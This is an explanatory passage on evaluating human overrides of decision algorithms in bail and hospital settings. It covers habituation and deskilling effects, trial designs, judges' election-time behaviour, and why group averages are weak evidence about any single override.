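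The test becomes harder to use when the algorithm has many inputs, because few cases are nearly identical. It also doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome. Detention prevents most misconduct, so an auditor can't just swap bail decisions and count the errors. The problem was smaller in the hospital study because a specialist usually decided later whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment, and the researchers could see whether discharged patients returned within 30 days. The test also pools everyone's decisions, so a group could pass because of a few excellent doctors even if the others add nothing.

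### How behaviour changes with use

Most trials cover an early period of use, and operators may behave differently once they know the system. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, of which only 51 dealt with this possibility. The paper proposes measuring four effects, illustrated here with invented error rates for decisions made in the same month.

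| Effect | Comparison | Errors per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Immediate** | First use of the tool, against never having had it | 15 against 20 |
| **Habituation** | Use after six months with the tool, against first use | 19 against 15 |
| **Global** | Use after six months with the tool, against never having had it | 19 against 20 |
| **Skilling** | Losing the tool after six months, against never having had it | 24 against 20 |

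In a one-day trial, operators using this tool would make five fewer errors per 100 decisions, but after six months the benefit has almost disappeared. Operators have also become worse at working without the tool, so the deployer can't safely switch it off. With another tool, the benefit could grow as operators learn which recommendations to reject.

A trial that shows a judge the advice in some cases and hides it in others, as in Wisconsin, can give a biased answer if using the tool changes how she decides later cases. Her decisions without the advice may be influenced by advice she saw earlier, and her decisions with it may differ from those she would make if she saw it in every case. Researchers tested the Wisconsin data for effects of earlier cases on later ones and found none, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect them.

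The randomised trial of AI Consult in Kenya gave some operators the tool throughout and others no tool at all. This is a good way to measure the global effect, but it can't separate the immediate effect from habituation. Wang and Baiocchi therefore suggest adding two groups of operators, one that starts using the tool at staggered times and one that stops. Their design needs many operators and assumes that the provider doesn't change the algorithm during the trial. Providers often update commercial systems, so a deployer may have to repeat the trial or keep checking results afterwards.

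Operators can also change their behaviour for reasons unrelated to experience with the tool. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. A study that covered only the weeks before an election would have been misleading about how often these judges override the algorithm.

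### An override policy and a single override

Average results can help a deployer decide when to allow overrides. The deployer might let operators override only when they have information the system lacks, or train them to use the factors the best judges rely on. Ben-Michael and colleagues propose having a person follow the system only in cases where it would make fewer or less serious errors than the person, even under the worst assumption about the outcomes nobody saw. The deployer still has to decide how many unnecessary detentions are as bad as one missed case of misconduct, because that can't be determined from the data.

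The same results are much weaker evidence about any one decision. In the invented bail example, the judge's overrides led to about ten more cases of misconduct than the algorithm's advice would have. But 70 of the 100 people she released against the advice stayed out of trouble, and about 20 of the 100 she detained against it would have committed misconduct if released. About 90 of her 200 overrides were therefore correct. Some of the other 110 may also have been reasonable, given what she knew.

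An operator's own record is better evidence than the group average, but it is still not enough to judge one override. Angelova and colleagues found that judges who did worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases also tended to do worse than it in the second half. A judge whose misconduct rate was predicted to be one point above the algorithm's was later 0.69 points above it, on average. But the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to show reliably whether a particular judge beat the algorithm. A court could use such figures to decide who might benefit from training, but they would be a poor basis for discipline.

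The research can affect how an auditor judges later overrides, because it changes what operators should know. Angelova and colleagues found that weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. If a court explains this to its judges, a judge who later detains a low-risk defendant only because of an out-of-state address will find it hard to defend the override.
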